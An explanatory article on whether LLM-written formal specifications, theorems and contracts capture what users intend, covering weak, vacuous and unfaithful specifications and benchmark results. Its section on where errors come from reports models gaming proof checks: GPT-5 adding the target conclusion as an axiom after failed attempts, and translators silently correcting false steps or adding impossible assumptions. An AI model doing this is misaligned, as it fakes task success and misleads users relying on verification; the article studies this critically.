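# Checking whether an AI-generated specification captures the intended goal

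## What a specification is and when it matches the intent

A specification is a statement of what must be achieved. A person or a tool checks a program, a plan or a proof against it, or an optimiser searches for whatever scores best under it. Writing a precise specification takes a lot of effort. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that it often takes more effort than verifying the program itself. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now draft specifications from a sentence or two of English. The draft can be well formed, pass every automatic check and still describe the wrong goal.

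The problem has much the same shape across several kinds of artefact:

- A program contract lists what must hold before a piece of code runs (preconditions) and what its output must satisfy when it ends (postconditions).
- A theorem statement, in a formal language such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, fixes what a proof has to prove.
- A planning problem gives a starting state, the available actions and a goal, and a planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
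- An optimisation model gives variables, constraints and a quantity to maximise or minimise, and a solver finds the best values.
- A reward function assigns a number to what an agent does, and training pushes that number up.
- A requirements document describes in prose what a system must do, and developers or coding agents build to it.

### From intent to product

Each of these starts with a person's intent, meaning what they want, including what they have not said and what they have not yet decided. The person puts the intent into words as a request. Someone, now often an LLM, turns the request into a specification, which the product (the program, proof, plan or policy) has to meet. Meaning can be lost between intent and request, because people leave things out, and between request and specification, because whoever writes the specification misreads the request or picks one of several possible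 readings.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, has a small example that shows both. A user asks for a program that, given a list of integers, will "remove duplicates". Take the list [1,2,3,2,4]. If the user wants one copy of each number, the answer is [1,2,3,4]. If the user wants to drop every number that occurs more than once, the 2 goes altogether and the answer is [1,3,4]. Each reading has a precise postcondition, here in Python. For keeping one copy:

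`result == [x for i, x in enumerate(numbers) if x not in numbers[:i]]`

This keeps a number only if it has not appeared earlier in the list. For dropping repeated numbers:

`result == [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]`

This keeps a number only if it occurs exactly once. Both lines are valid Python, and a tester can run either against any candidate program. They disagree on every list with repeats but agree on every list without them, so an example like [1,3,4] would not reveal the difference. Someone tidying a mailing list wants the one-copy version, while someone looking for customers who ordered exactly once wants the other. Only the user can choose between them, because neither the rules of Python nor a verifier can determine which one is intended.

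According to Lahiri, LLMs typically answer with a one-line program that keeps one copy of each number. If the user wanted repeated numbers removed entirely, the loss happened between intent and request, since the program is a fair reading of the words. If the user had written "remove every number that appears more than once" and received the one-copy postcondition, the loss would lie between request and specification. The user may also never have considered the order of the result. Both postconditions above order it by where each number first appears, but nothing in the request rules out a program that keeps the last copy instead and returns [1,3,2,4].

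Most benchmarks measure only what is lost between the request and the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) takes the written requirement as given and provides 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal artefact, each labelled for whether the artefact means what the requirement asks for. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark from 1,403 C programs written for programming contests and filters out problems with incomplete descriptions. This filtering is sensible when a benchmark needs a right answer for every item, but it excludes the kind of incomplete description that most people give a coding assistant. Lahiri similarly distinguishes autoformalization, which translates a complete text into formal logic, from what he calls "intent formalization", which starts from a prompt that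 is incomplete by nature. Good scores on autoformalization are weak evidence of how well a system handles intent formalization.

### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks that the product meets the specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is the right one. Easterbrook (2004) says in *What are requirements?* that checking a program against a precise specification is entirely objective and can be automated, whereas validation is inherently subjective because it depends on someone's judgement of what is needed in the real world.

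A verifier, the tool that does the objective part, takes a program and a specification as its inputs. The request is not among them. Amster and colleagues' benchmark contains a neat demonstration in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In 62 of its pairs the contract and the code are untouched textbook examples, and only the English description above them is wrong. Dafny reports success on all 62, as it must, since the description plays no part in the proof. It also reports success on the other 120 defective pairs, where the contract itself is wrong. (The benchmark admits only defects that pass verification, so these figures are no estimate of how often such defects occur.)

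### Sound, complete, faithful

A specification can be too strict or too loose. Lahiri calls it sound if it does not reject valid implementations, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. A specification that accepts results it should reject is called weak. Some papers say "correctness" instead of soundness. Papers usually report completeness as the percentage of deliberately altered, wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

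Lahiri's postcondition for the reading that removes every number occurring more than once is sound but incomplete, even though an expert wrote it for an article about precision. It requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the result. On [1,2,3,2,4], it accepts [1,3,4], as it should. It also accepts [4,3,1], which may or may not matter to the user, and [1,3,4,4], which contains a duplicate.

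Wang and colleagues give the strict definition of a faithful specification. Write Beh(R) for the behaviours that the requirement allows and Beh(S) for those that the specification allows. For a function on lists, a behaviour is an input together with an output. Soundness means that everything in Beh(R) is also in Beh(S), completeness that everything in Beh(S) is also in Beh(R). Faithfulness is both at once:

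Beh(S) = Beh(R)

When a verifier proves a program correct, it establishes that the program's behaviours lie inside Beh(S). If the specification is complete, they also lie inside Beh(R), so the program does what the requirement demands. If the specification is weak, the proof doesn't settle whether the program meets the requirement. Wang and colleagues point out that a faulty program must fail verification against a faithful specification, so when the quality of the code is unknown, a pass may mean that the specification is wrong.

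In the study, R is the written problem description. If R is the user's request instead, the equation defines a faithful translation of that request. The equation covers what the user cares about only if R is the intent, which is not written down anywhere.

Many useful specifications do not satisfy the equation. Suppose a contract for sorting requires only that the output be in increasing order. The contract is sound, and it catches a program that leaves 7 in front of 3. But Amster and colleagues point out that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also meets the contract, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The contract should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Yang and colleagues give a full specification for a slightly harder task, sorting only the elements at every third position of a list. It has three conditions: the output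 is a rearrangement of the input, the other positions keep their values, and the values at every third position are in non-decreasing order. For the input [5,1,2,3,8,9,4], these conditions allow only one answer, [3,1,2,4,8,9,5]. Without the rearrangement condition, [0,1,2,0,8,9,0] would also pass.

Partial specifications can still be useful. A single test, that [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4], constrains only one of infinitely many inputs, but it settles which reading of "remove duplicates" the user has in mind. Lahiri places tests at the low-effort end of a range that runs through contracts to specifications complete enough to generate the code, and argues that teams should go as far along this range as their need for reliability justifies. However, passing a partial specification does not show that a program meets the whole requirement. Yang and colleagues make this criticism of verification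 research in general, where a specification may be enough to prove one chosen property but still be far too permissive to describe the program.

Nobody can look up Beh(R) and compare a specification against it. A reference specification is another formalization of the same request, so it can be wrong too. Yang and colleagues had experts write and cross-review reference specifications for 164 short programming problems, which took several person-weeks, and they concede that experts may also overlook subtle errors. Substitutes that take less work are worse. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), which covers specifications in the formal language TLA+, reports that earlier resources graded a specification by whether it resembled a reference or whether it parsed, and neither shows that it is correct. On one fixed set of model outputs, the share graded correct went from 10.0% to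 1.7% when the researchers varied only choices that earlier benchmarks had left unstated. A reported success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the graders counted as a match.

This problem differs from a better-known one, in which an optimiser exploits a specification that a person wrote. For example, a person might write the sorting contract with only the ordering condition, and a code-writing system optimising to pass it might produce a program that returns an empty list. When an LLM writes the contract, a weak specification can do harm even if nothing exploits it. The program may sort correctly, but its proof guarantees much less than the user believes. A generated specification can also be too strict and reject correct work, whereas exploitation requires one that is too loose. Stronger defences against cheating would not fix a specification that is too loose or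 too strict. The two problems occur together when a system optimises hard against a weak specification that it or another system wrote.

### Assumptions about the world

Sorting a list happens entirely inside the computer. Most things people want do not, and for those a specification can be exactly right about the machine and still fail. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the condition for this in the 1990s, in a framework that, as Zave describes it, makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements engineering is successfully complete. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, states it in one line:

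E, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world, such as a lift coming when someone presses the button. S is the specification, which may mention only what the machine can sense or control, such as a floor sensor and a motor switch. E is the set of assumptions about the environment, which hold whatever the machine does. For example, the car rises when the motor runs with its polarity set upwards. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows by deduction from E and S alone.

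Easterbrook gives an aircraft example, which he credits to Jackson. Reverse thrust slows a plane on the ground but is extremely dangerous in the air, so the requirement is that it be available only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, but it can sense pulses from the wheels, so the specification makes reverse thrust available if and only if there are wheel pulses. This specification satisfies the requirement under two assumptions, that the wheels pulse exactly when they turn and that they turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

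On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the landing, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The plane overran the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook notes that several factors contributed, but in terms of his example, the false assumption was that a plane moving on the runway has turning wheels. O'Reilly's textbook section *11.2 Reliability requirements* reports that the inquiry found the braking software had operated according to its specification.

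Easterbrook counts deducing the requirements (R) from the specification (S) and the assumptions about the environment (E) as part of verification, because a tool could check the deduction if someone wrote all three precisely enough. In practice, people do it by hand, if at all. Checking whether E is true is part of validation. An LLM that turns a customer's wish into a specification has to make assumptions about the environment, and unless it writes them down, a reviewer can't check them against the world.

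The vocabulary of R needs the same care. Jackson gives the example of an airline system built around the word "flight". Is a cancelled flight a flight? Can one flight consist of two legs on different planes? Whoever writes a formal specification has to settle these questions, even if the request leaves them open by using the word in its everyday sense.

### Who can settle it

Lahiri concludes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". In software testing, an oracle is a source of correct answers. He argues that code can be tested against its specification, but a generated specification has no independent ground truth to be checked against, because the intent exists only in the user's head. Writing tests does not avoid this problem, since Lahiri counts even the expected output of a single test as a small formalization of intent, and somebody has to confirm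 that it is the output they want.

Only the user seems able to settle choices that the request leaves open, as "remove duplicates" shows. But anyone can reject the output [1,3,4,4] without consulting the user, because no reading of that request allows a duplicate in the result. When the text is as complete as a contest problem, Wang and colleagues can reasonably treat the written requirement as the oracle. The user also has no special authority over E. Whether wheels turn on a wet runway, for example, doesn't depend on what the airline wants, so an engineer or a measurement has to settle it.

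A person can also know what they intend and still misread a specification. Lahiri reports that expert reviewers labelled a Dafny contract for finding the common elements of two lists "strong", although an empty list satisfies it. The intent itself is not always settled. Easterbrook observes that two people may understand the real requirements differently, and that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of new things it should do. Some of what a specification must state is therefore undecided until someone asks the user, and each question takes the user's time. Lahiri proposes designing the exchange to yield as many correct specifications as possible per question.

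## How a well-formed specification can say the wrong thing

Some mistakes are common in specifications, and a reviewer who knows them can look for them directly. The table lists eight, each with an automatic check that can miss it. A type-checker tests whether every expression is of the right kind, so it rejects a comparison between a number and a list, for example. A prover searches for a proof.

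| Error | Request | Specification | What still accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | Sort a list | The output is in increasing order | A verifier, for a program that returns an empty list |
| Too strong | Return a position where x occurs | Return the first position where x occurs | A verifier, for a program that searches from the left |
| Vacuous | At some point the speed passes 100 and stays there for 20 seconds | At some point, if the speed is over 100, it stays there for 20 seconds | Every test drive |
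| Dropped hypothesis | If b is not 0, then (a / b) × b = a | (a / b) × b = a | A type-checker |
| Swapped quantifiers | Some x in the set is at least as large as every y in it | For every y in the set, some x in it is at least as large | A type-checker and a prover |
| Invented assumption | Show that P holds | Assume P, then show that P holds | A type-checker and a prover |
| Changed type | A claim about real numbers | The same claim about whole numbers | A type-checker, sometimes a prover |
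| Ambiguity settled silently | Insert an item at a valid index | "Valid" means below the current size of the list | A compiler |

### Too weak or too strong

The weak sorting contract omits the condition that the output contain the same items as the input. That condition is easy to get slightly wrong. Someone might write it as "whatever occurs in one list occurs in the other". *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) notes that this is enough for lists without repeats. But for the input [2,2,1], it also accepts the output [1,2], which has lost a 2.

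LLMs make the same kind of mistake. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests models on writing specifications for the Rust verifier Verus, includes a problem where two paired numbers must have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that they not both be even. Every correct pair meets that condition, but so does (3, 6), which has a common factor of 3. AI-written mathematical statements can similarly omit part of a conclusion. When two Lean experts reviewed 100 of them for *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), the errors they found included an "if and only if" reduced to one direction.

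*Re:Form* (2025) classes 60 of 115 failed Dafny specifications as weak, 51 as unverifiable and 4 as trivial. The weak ones often verified on their own and failed only when compared with a reference. Some were classed as weak because that comparison did not parse, so the true share is probably lower than the reported 52%.

A specification that is too strong is usually easy to notice because it rejects something that works. For example, *CodeSpecBench* (2026) includes a generated specification with an incorrect upper limit of 100 million, which failed on a test case containing 134,217,727. But a verifier checks only the program it is given, so the proof succeeds if that program happens to satisfy the extra condition. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared generated contracts for 110 programs with manual ones and found one such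 postcondition, which was stricter than the task required but consistent with the code. Such a postcondition causes problems when someone replaces the program with another correct one and the verifier rejects it. A contract that follows faulty code is worse, because it can let the fault through. Wang and colleagues found that, among specifications that let faulty code through, those that follow the code's faults outnumber those that are merely too weak.

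### Assumptions lost and added

A theorem or contract guarantees its conclusion whenever its assumptions hold, so an extra assumption makes the guarantee weaker than intended, and a missing one makes it stronger. A reviewer who reads only the conclusion will miss both errors.

One *Verus-SpecGym* problem guarantees that, of n given rectangles, at least n−1 share a common point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that checked the coordinates of each rectangle but omitted this guarantee. The correctness of the output depends on the guarantee, so no proof can succeed without it. A developer who sees the proof fail may well look for a bug in the program.

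An added assumption is harder to notice because it makes proofs easier. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) re-examined a benchmark of mathematical problems stated in Lean and found some statements that were easier to prove than the original problems. Some had an extra assumption, and others covered only non-negative real numbers when the original covered all real numbers. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict one another. No situation meets all of them, so the theorem holds whatever its conclusion is.

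### Three versions of one theorem

In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) give three Lean versions of the textbook statement that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. All three versions type-check, and each takes a compact set K and a function f that is continuous on K.

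- Version A also assumes that K is not empty. It concludes that there is an x in K such that, for all y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).
- Version B has the same conclusion but does not assume that K is non-empty.
- Version C keeps the assumption but changes the conclusion: for all y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Version A is faithful, but Version B is false because the empty set is compact and contains no x. The English sentence doesn't mention this case either, because mathematicians assume that the set is nonempty.

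Version C is true, but it is a different theorem from version A. Version A requires a single x that works for every y, while version C lets x depend on y. The proof of version C can therefore choose x = y, since f(y) ≤ f(y) always holds, and it never uses compactness or continuity. For example, the function f(x) = x has no maximum on the open interval (0, 1), because for every value there is a larger one, but it still satisfies the conclusion of version C.

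A prover that tries all three can expose B by finding the counterexample. It will correctly accept both A and C, since both are true. A proof establishes that a statement is true, but not that it is the statement someone wanted.

Using the prover to check whether A and C are equivalent doesn't help either, because any two proved theorems trivially imply each other. Mohammad and Sheikh define a faithful formalization as one that is provably equivalent to the versions competent mathematicians would accept. Read literally, this definition counts C as faithful. The flaw in C is visible in its proof, which doesn't use the two main assumptions.

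The same paper measures how many errors the usual checks catch, using Lean statements altered by mechanical rules. Type-checking flagged 11.4% of the altered statements. Attempting to prove each statement, and flagging it if no proof was found in the allotted time, caught 41.2%. (The abstract credits the 41.2% to type-checking, but the results table assigns it to the proof attempts.) The proof attempts flagged 62% of the altered hypotheses, 46% of the altered quantifiers and 18% of the changed types. The exact figures deserve some caution because this is a small workshop paper written mainly to promote its own detection method. Still, one would expect hypotheses to rank above types, since dropping a hypothesis often makes a theorem false, while changing a type often leaves it provable.

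### A requirement that every car meets

People with training make these mistakes too. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked users who knew temporal logic, a notation for conditions that unfold over time, to formalize requirements for a vehicle. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds the speed v goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. A user with a background in formal logic answered:

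◇[0,30] ( v > 100 ⇒ □[0,20] v > 100 )

The diamond with [0,30] means "at some moment in the next 30 seconds", the box with [0,20] means "at every moment of the next 20 seconds", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula is therefore true if the following holds for at least one moment in the first 30 seconds: if the speed is over 100, it stays over 100 for 20 seconds.

Suppose the speed is 100 or less at some moment in those 30 seconds. The "if" part is then false at that moment, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false "if" part counts as true. One such moment is enough for the formula to hold, so a parked car satisfies it.

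If the speed is instead above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, then it is above 100 at time 0 and for the next 20 seconds, so the formula holds again. These two cases cover every possible drive, so the formula is a tautology and no test can fail it.

The intended formula is shorter:

◇[0,30] □[0,20] v > 100

The mistake probably comes from a pattern that is correct for requirements about every moment. "Whenever the speed goes over 100, the engine speed stays above 4,000" needs an "if" because it should ignore moments when the car is slow. A requirement about at least one moment needs "and", because with "if" any moment when the car is slow would satisfy it.

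A tool can catch this error without access to the request by checking whether any behaviour would violate the formula. Dokhanchi and colleagues ran such a check on 87 formulas that people had written with a graphical tool. Five were either tautologies or impossible to satisfy, and the speed formula above appeared again. Of the rest, nine contained a redundant part and another five contained a part that had no effect.

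Redundancy can be a symptom of a misreading. For the same speed requirement, one participant wrote that the speed exceeds 100 at some moment in the first 30 seconds and at some moment in the first 20. The first condition is redundant because the second implies it. Looking into the redundancy would show the participant that the formula treats the 20 seconds as a deadline, while the requirement treats them as a duration. The remaining 68 formulas passed, which means only that they had none of these three defects.

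Some vacuity depends on the system rather than the formula. "Every request eventually receives an acknowledgement" is a good requirement, but a test run with no requests also satisfies it, so the tester has to make sure that requests occur.

### Choices the request leaves open

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) is the source of the "valid index" example in the table. In it, a Java method inserts an element into a list, and an English sentence states that if the index is valid, the new element will be at that index afterwards. A list of three elements has positions 0, 1 and 2. Position 3 is not valid for reading, but it is valid for inserting, because inserting there adds to the end of the list. One candidate formalization requires the index to be less than the size of the list, which excludes insertion at the end. Another fails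 when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no object". The English sentence mentions neither case, and both candidates look reasonable at first reading.

A specification can also be wrong because its writer overlooked a convention of the formal language. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, lists misformalizations of this kind. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and subtraction on them stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. A writer who has positive whole numbers in mind can write a statement that is false only at 0, or one that is true only because a difference can't be negative.

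Its list also covers errors in the source. A typo may be introduced when a problem is copied from one paper to another, or the problem's author may have written something they clearly didn't mean. A translation can then follow the request as written without capturing the intent. Correcting the source may be right, but the person who supplied it needs to know about the change.

### When the translation hides the mistake

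Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, study what happens when the input is wrong. They look at systems that translate the steps of a mathematical argument into Lean so that a prover can check each one, and they distinguish three kinds of unfaithful translation:

- Error induction turns a valid step into a false formal statement.
- Silent correction turns an invalid step into a true formal statement.
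- Semantic drift covers every other change of meaning.

In one case of error induction, the original step stated that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 when a, b and c are the three roots of x³ + 3x − 1. A translation model called Herald kept the fact that abc = 1 but dropped the condition that the numbers are roots. The prover refuted the resulting statement with 1, −1 and −1, whose product is 1 and whose cubes add up to −1. An extreme example of drift would be a translator that outputs 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one. Its outputs would always have the correct truth value but would keep none of the original content.

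Silent correction does the most damage when the purpose of formalizing is to find mistakes. One altered step claimed that 2 × 54 = 118, but the StepFun translation model wrote a theorem with the correct value, 108. When the prover proves that theorem, the user sees that the step passed, although it is wrong. Error induction at least produces a failed proof that somebody may investigate, whereas silent correction gives no warning about the errors the check was meant to catch. Liu and colleagues make the same point about code. Many tools choose between interpretations of an assertion by assuming that it is true of the program, which defeats the purpose if the programmer wrote the assertion to find a bug.

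To measure how often translation systems silently correct false steps, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as error-free and had GPT-5.2 alter each one to make it false. On average, three LLM judges considered 97.8% of the alterations effective. Eight systems translated the original and altered steps, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. All four specialised translation models showed high levels of silent correction. Goedel, the one that did best on valid steps, also had the highest level on the three harder problem sets.

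The benchmark counts a correction whenever the prover proves the translation of a false step, but some of these translations don't correct the error. Given a false claim that a line segment is 12 units long, GPT-5.2 produced the theorem 12 = 12. Claude Opus 4.7 was given the false equation "change = amount paid + total cost" and made it an assumption of the theorem that was supposed to test it. In another problem, x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² is 45. When the step was altered to claim 51, the Kimina model declared x a natural number, although it had declared x a real number for the original step. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and any conclusion can be proved from it.

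The four general-purpose models had lower rates of silent correction than the specialised ones. But their prompt included an instruction not to correct mathematical errors, along with examples of false statements translated unchanged, so the comparison can't show whether the models or the prompt caused the lower rates. The instruction is still worth copying, since it is only one sentence long.

### Where the errors come from

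A frequent explanation is that a model fills a gap in the request with the most common reading. This fits Lahiri's report that LLMs asked to "remove duplicates" typically keep one copy of each number. But none of these studies varies how common a reading is while keeping the request the same, so the explanation remains a conjecture. It also can't explain Herald's error, because the problem included the missing condition.

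A second explanation is that the system keeps revising until a checker accepts the result, and changes the specification's meaning to get a proof through. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested this on 303 logic problems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models turned English premises into Lean axioms (statements that Lean takes as given) and then tried to prove or disprove a conclusion. They could revise up to three times after a compiler error.

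When a model wrote the axioms and the proof in one pass, the researchers found no systematic cheating. Even when told to prove a particular answer, the models often reported failure. Of the 124 proofs that reached a wrong answer, an LLM judge rated the axioms faithful in 95. A hint that a literal translation might not be enough raised the unfaithful share of these wrong proofs from 16% (12 proofs) to 35% (17 proofs), but these counts are small.

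The result changed when the researchers fixed the axioms first and asked for the proof in a separate stage. GPT-5 then added axioms of its own in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. The additions tended to follow failed attempts. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not others, the runs with additions took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the runs without. This is good evidence that GPT-5 does this in this set-up. It doesn't show that revision alone causes the behaviour, because the one-pass condition allowed revision too.

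Cornish and colleagues suggest that models trained to produce provable Lean learn to repair false inputs as a side effect. The pattern across their four specialised models is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it by training a model differently, which they leave to future work.

These errors go undetected because the checker is not given the original request. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three different postconditions for one method in separate attempts. One was too weak, one too strong and one correct, and the Dafny verifier accepted the code with each. A solver can likewise find a solution to an optimisation model with the wrong objective and report no error.

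Anyone who keeps the original axioms can find the ones GPT-5 added by comparing the two files. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added any. Its errors were in the first translation, which has no earlier formal version to compare it with. In one problem, the conclusion was about a design by Max, and DeepSeek-R1 formalized it as a design that Max adores. The Lean code compiled, and the LLM judge missed the change.

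## Generating specifications for programs: what the model sees and when it stops

Someone who asks an LLM for a program contract has to decide whether to show it the requirement, the code or both, and when to stop sending the draft back for repair. Earlier repair tools stop when the verifier accepts the program, which is reasonable if the code is correct. If the code is faulty, no specification faithful to the requirement can pass, so the loop either runs out of attempts or ends with a specification that doesn't match the requirement.

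A model given only the requirement, and not the code, cannot write loop invariants, which a verifier usually needs to prove anything about a program with a loop. A loop invariant is a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it, and writing one requires knowing how the loop works.

### Requirement, code or both

Wang and colleagues tested both choices on their 1,403 C programs for 500 contest problems. Each problem has one correct program, and the other 903 programs run normally but give wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote specifications in ACSL, an annotation language for C, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove each program with a 30-second limit. The researchers turned off the models' thinking mode to keep the answers concise, so the results may understate what the models can do.

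For the 500 correct programs, each model wrote specifications from the code alone, from the requirement and the code, or from the requirement and the function's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and output). The table gives the share of specifications that Frama-C verified, with all three models combined.

| Correct programs | Code alone | Requirement and code | Requirement and signature |
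|---|---|---|---|
| No branches or loops | 61% | 60% | 54% |
| Branches, no loops | 62% | 54% | 32% |
| Single loops | 18% | 13% | 1% |
| Nested loops | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| All | 22.73% | 18.47% | 9.27% |

On the simplest programs, specifications written from the signature verify almost as often as those written from the code. On programs with branches, they verify about half as often, and on programs with loops, where the verifier needs invariants, they almost never verify. Nearly four in five of the programs contain loops, so the low total for signatures largely reflects the need for invariants. The totals don't show that specifications written from the code describe the problem better, also because a weak specification verifies against a correct program.

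One of the contest problems shows how a more faithful specification can be harder to prove. The task is to count the cells in a rhombus on a grid. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds every cell that shares a side with the previous rhombus, so the sizes are 1, 5, 13, 25 and so on. The program computes the size directly, returning 2n(n − 1) + 1 for order n, which is correct.

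From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition saying that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1. This is the expression in the program's return statement, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 also had the requirement, it followed the definition in the problem instead:

rc(1) = 1, and rc(n) = rc(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) for n ≥ 2

The postcondition then required the result to equal rc(n). Proving this means showing that the formula and the step-by-step definition agree for every n. The proof takes one line of induction by hand, because if rc(n − 1) = 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1, then adding 4(n − 1) gives 2n(n − 1) + 1. Frama-C and its solvers could not do this induction automatically, so verification failed even though the program and the specification were correct.

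A reviewer can compare the second specification with the problem line by line, but the first only repeats the code. If the program had returned 2n(n + 1) + 1, which wrongly gives five cells for order 1, a contract copied from it would have passed just as quickly. The first contract's precondition also seems to come from the limit on integer size rather than from the problem. It allows n from 0 to 32,768, the largest n for which the answer fits in a 32-bit integer, but the problem doesn't define a rhombus of order 0.

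Giving the model code helps less when its specification is scored on meaning. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) scored generated specifications in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, by comparing them with reference specifications instead of checking whether a program verified. Adding correct code to the prompt brought "minimal or negative improvement". They suggest that implementation details may act as noise or lead the model to require too much.

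Verification rates also depend on how formally the prompt states the requirement. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) always included the code in the prompt and varied how much of the contract was already formal. VeriFast is a verifier suited to C programs that build linked structures in memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all older models, annotated 303 functions without a repair loop, and 31.4% of the results verified. The rate was 24.6% when English comments described the behaviour and 39.9% when the prompt contained a full formal contract.

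The English comments also accounted for 114 of the 116 contracts that came out weaker than the input. Judging whether a contract is weaker than an English comment is partly subjective, and the reviewers initially disagreed on many of these cases, but that can't explain a difference as large as 114 to 2. A model given a formal contract can leave it unchanged while working on the proof, but a model given only English has to write the contract and make the proof succeed at the same time.

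### What a pass and a failure mean

For each of the 903 faulty programs, Wang and colleagues gave the models the requirement and the code without saying that the code was wrong. GPT-5.5 produced 727 specifications with valid syntax, and verification failed for 694 of them (95%), as it should for a faulty program. Because a proof can fail for many reasons, that percentage is not necessarily the model's success rate.

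To find out why, the researchers turned each specification into checks that run alongside the program, and ran up to 40 contest tests on it. They sorted the specifications into four classes, with a fifth for those they could not classify:

- Faithful (they call it "correct"): verification fails, and the specification matches the requirement.
- Wrong: verification fails, but the specification doesn't match the requirement.
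- Misled: verification succeeds because the specification follows the faulty code.
- Weak: verification succeeds because the specification is too loose to expose the fault.

Of GPT-5.5's 694 failures, 235 came from specifications classed as faithful, 156 came from wrong ones, and 303 were unclassified. The faithful specifications covered 26% of the faulty programs. The other 33 specifications accepted a faulty program, 27 because they were misled and 6 because they were weak. The two other models wrote faithful specifications for 25% and 24% of the faulty programs, although far fewer of their specifications were valid.

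The same model and the same kind of prompt on the correct programs give the other half of the comparison.

| GPT-5.5, requirement and code | Invalid specification | Verification succeeds | Verification fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 correct programs | 116 | 126 | 258 |
| 903 faulty programs | 176 | 33 | 694 |

A pass is fairly good evidence that a program is correct. Only 36% of the programs in the benchmark are correct, but 79% of those that passed are (126 of 159). A failure is much weaker evidence that a program is faulty. Of the 952 programs that failed with a valid specification, 73% are faulty, compared with 64% of the whole benchmark. These percentages depend on the mix of programs, so they would differ for a team whose code is usually right. The failure rates for correct and faulty programs should carry over better. GPT-5.5's valid specifications failed on 67% of correct programs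 and 95% of faulty ones, so most programs fail either way.

Neither result establishes whether the specification is faithful. A correct program can pass even if its contract is weak, and only about a third of the failures on faulty programs came from specifications classed as faithful.

The VeriFast study gives a better idea of the other failures. Fan and colleagues repaired 354 failing functions by hand and recorded 1,652 errors. Only 6% were logical errors, such as an invariant too weak to support the conclusion. Another 23% were syntax or type errors, and in the remaining 71% the specification was not logically wrong but left out something the verifier needed. For example, a function with 16 lines of code that adds an item to the end of a linked list needs 34 lines of supporting annotations, and one missing line can make the proof fail. The sample favoured functions that had failed often,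 and other verifiers need less help than VeriFast. These results are still a good reason not to start looking for a bug in the program as soon as a proof fails.

Wang and colleagues' automatic checks left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified, more than they labelled faithful. Many of these use definitions and axioms too complex for the checks, as the step-by-step rhombus specification does. If all 303 were faithful, GPT-5.5's rate would rise from 26% to 60%. When people reviewed 50 of its specifications, they judged 15 faithful, while the automatic rule labelled 7 faithful. Agreement between the two was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample had a much higher share of misled specifications than the full set, so it can't be used to correct the overall figure.

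Other features of the rule raise the count. A specification needs to catch only a little over 40% of the program's wrong outputs to count as faithful, and the rule for this class doesn't check whether it also rejects correct ones. The distinction between misled and weak specifications is even less reliable, because the rule calls a specification weak if it accepts most of the program's wrong outputs, and one copied from the faulty code would accept them too. The split doesn't affect the count of 33 accepted programs, and it may be roughly right, since the human reviewers reached the same totals in their sample, 19 misled and 6 weak.

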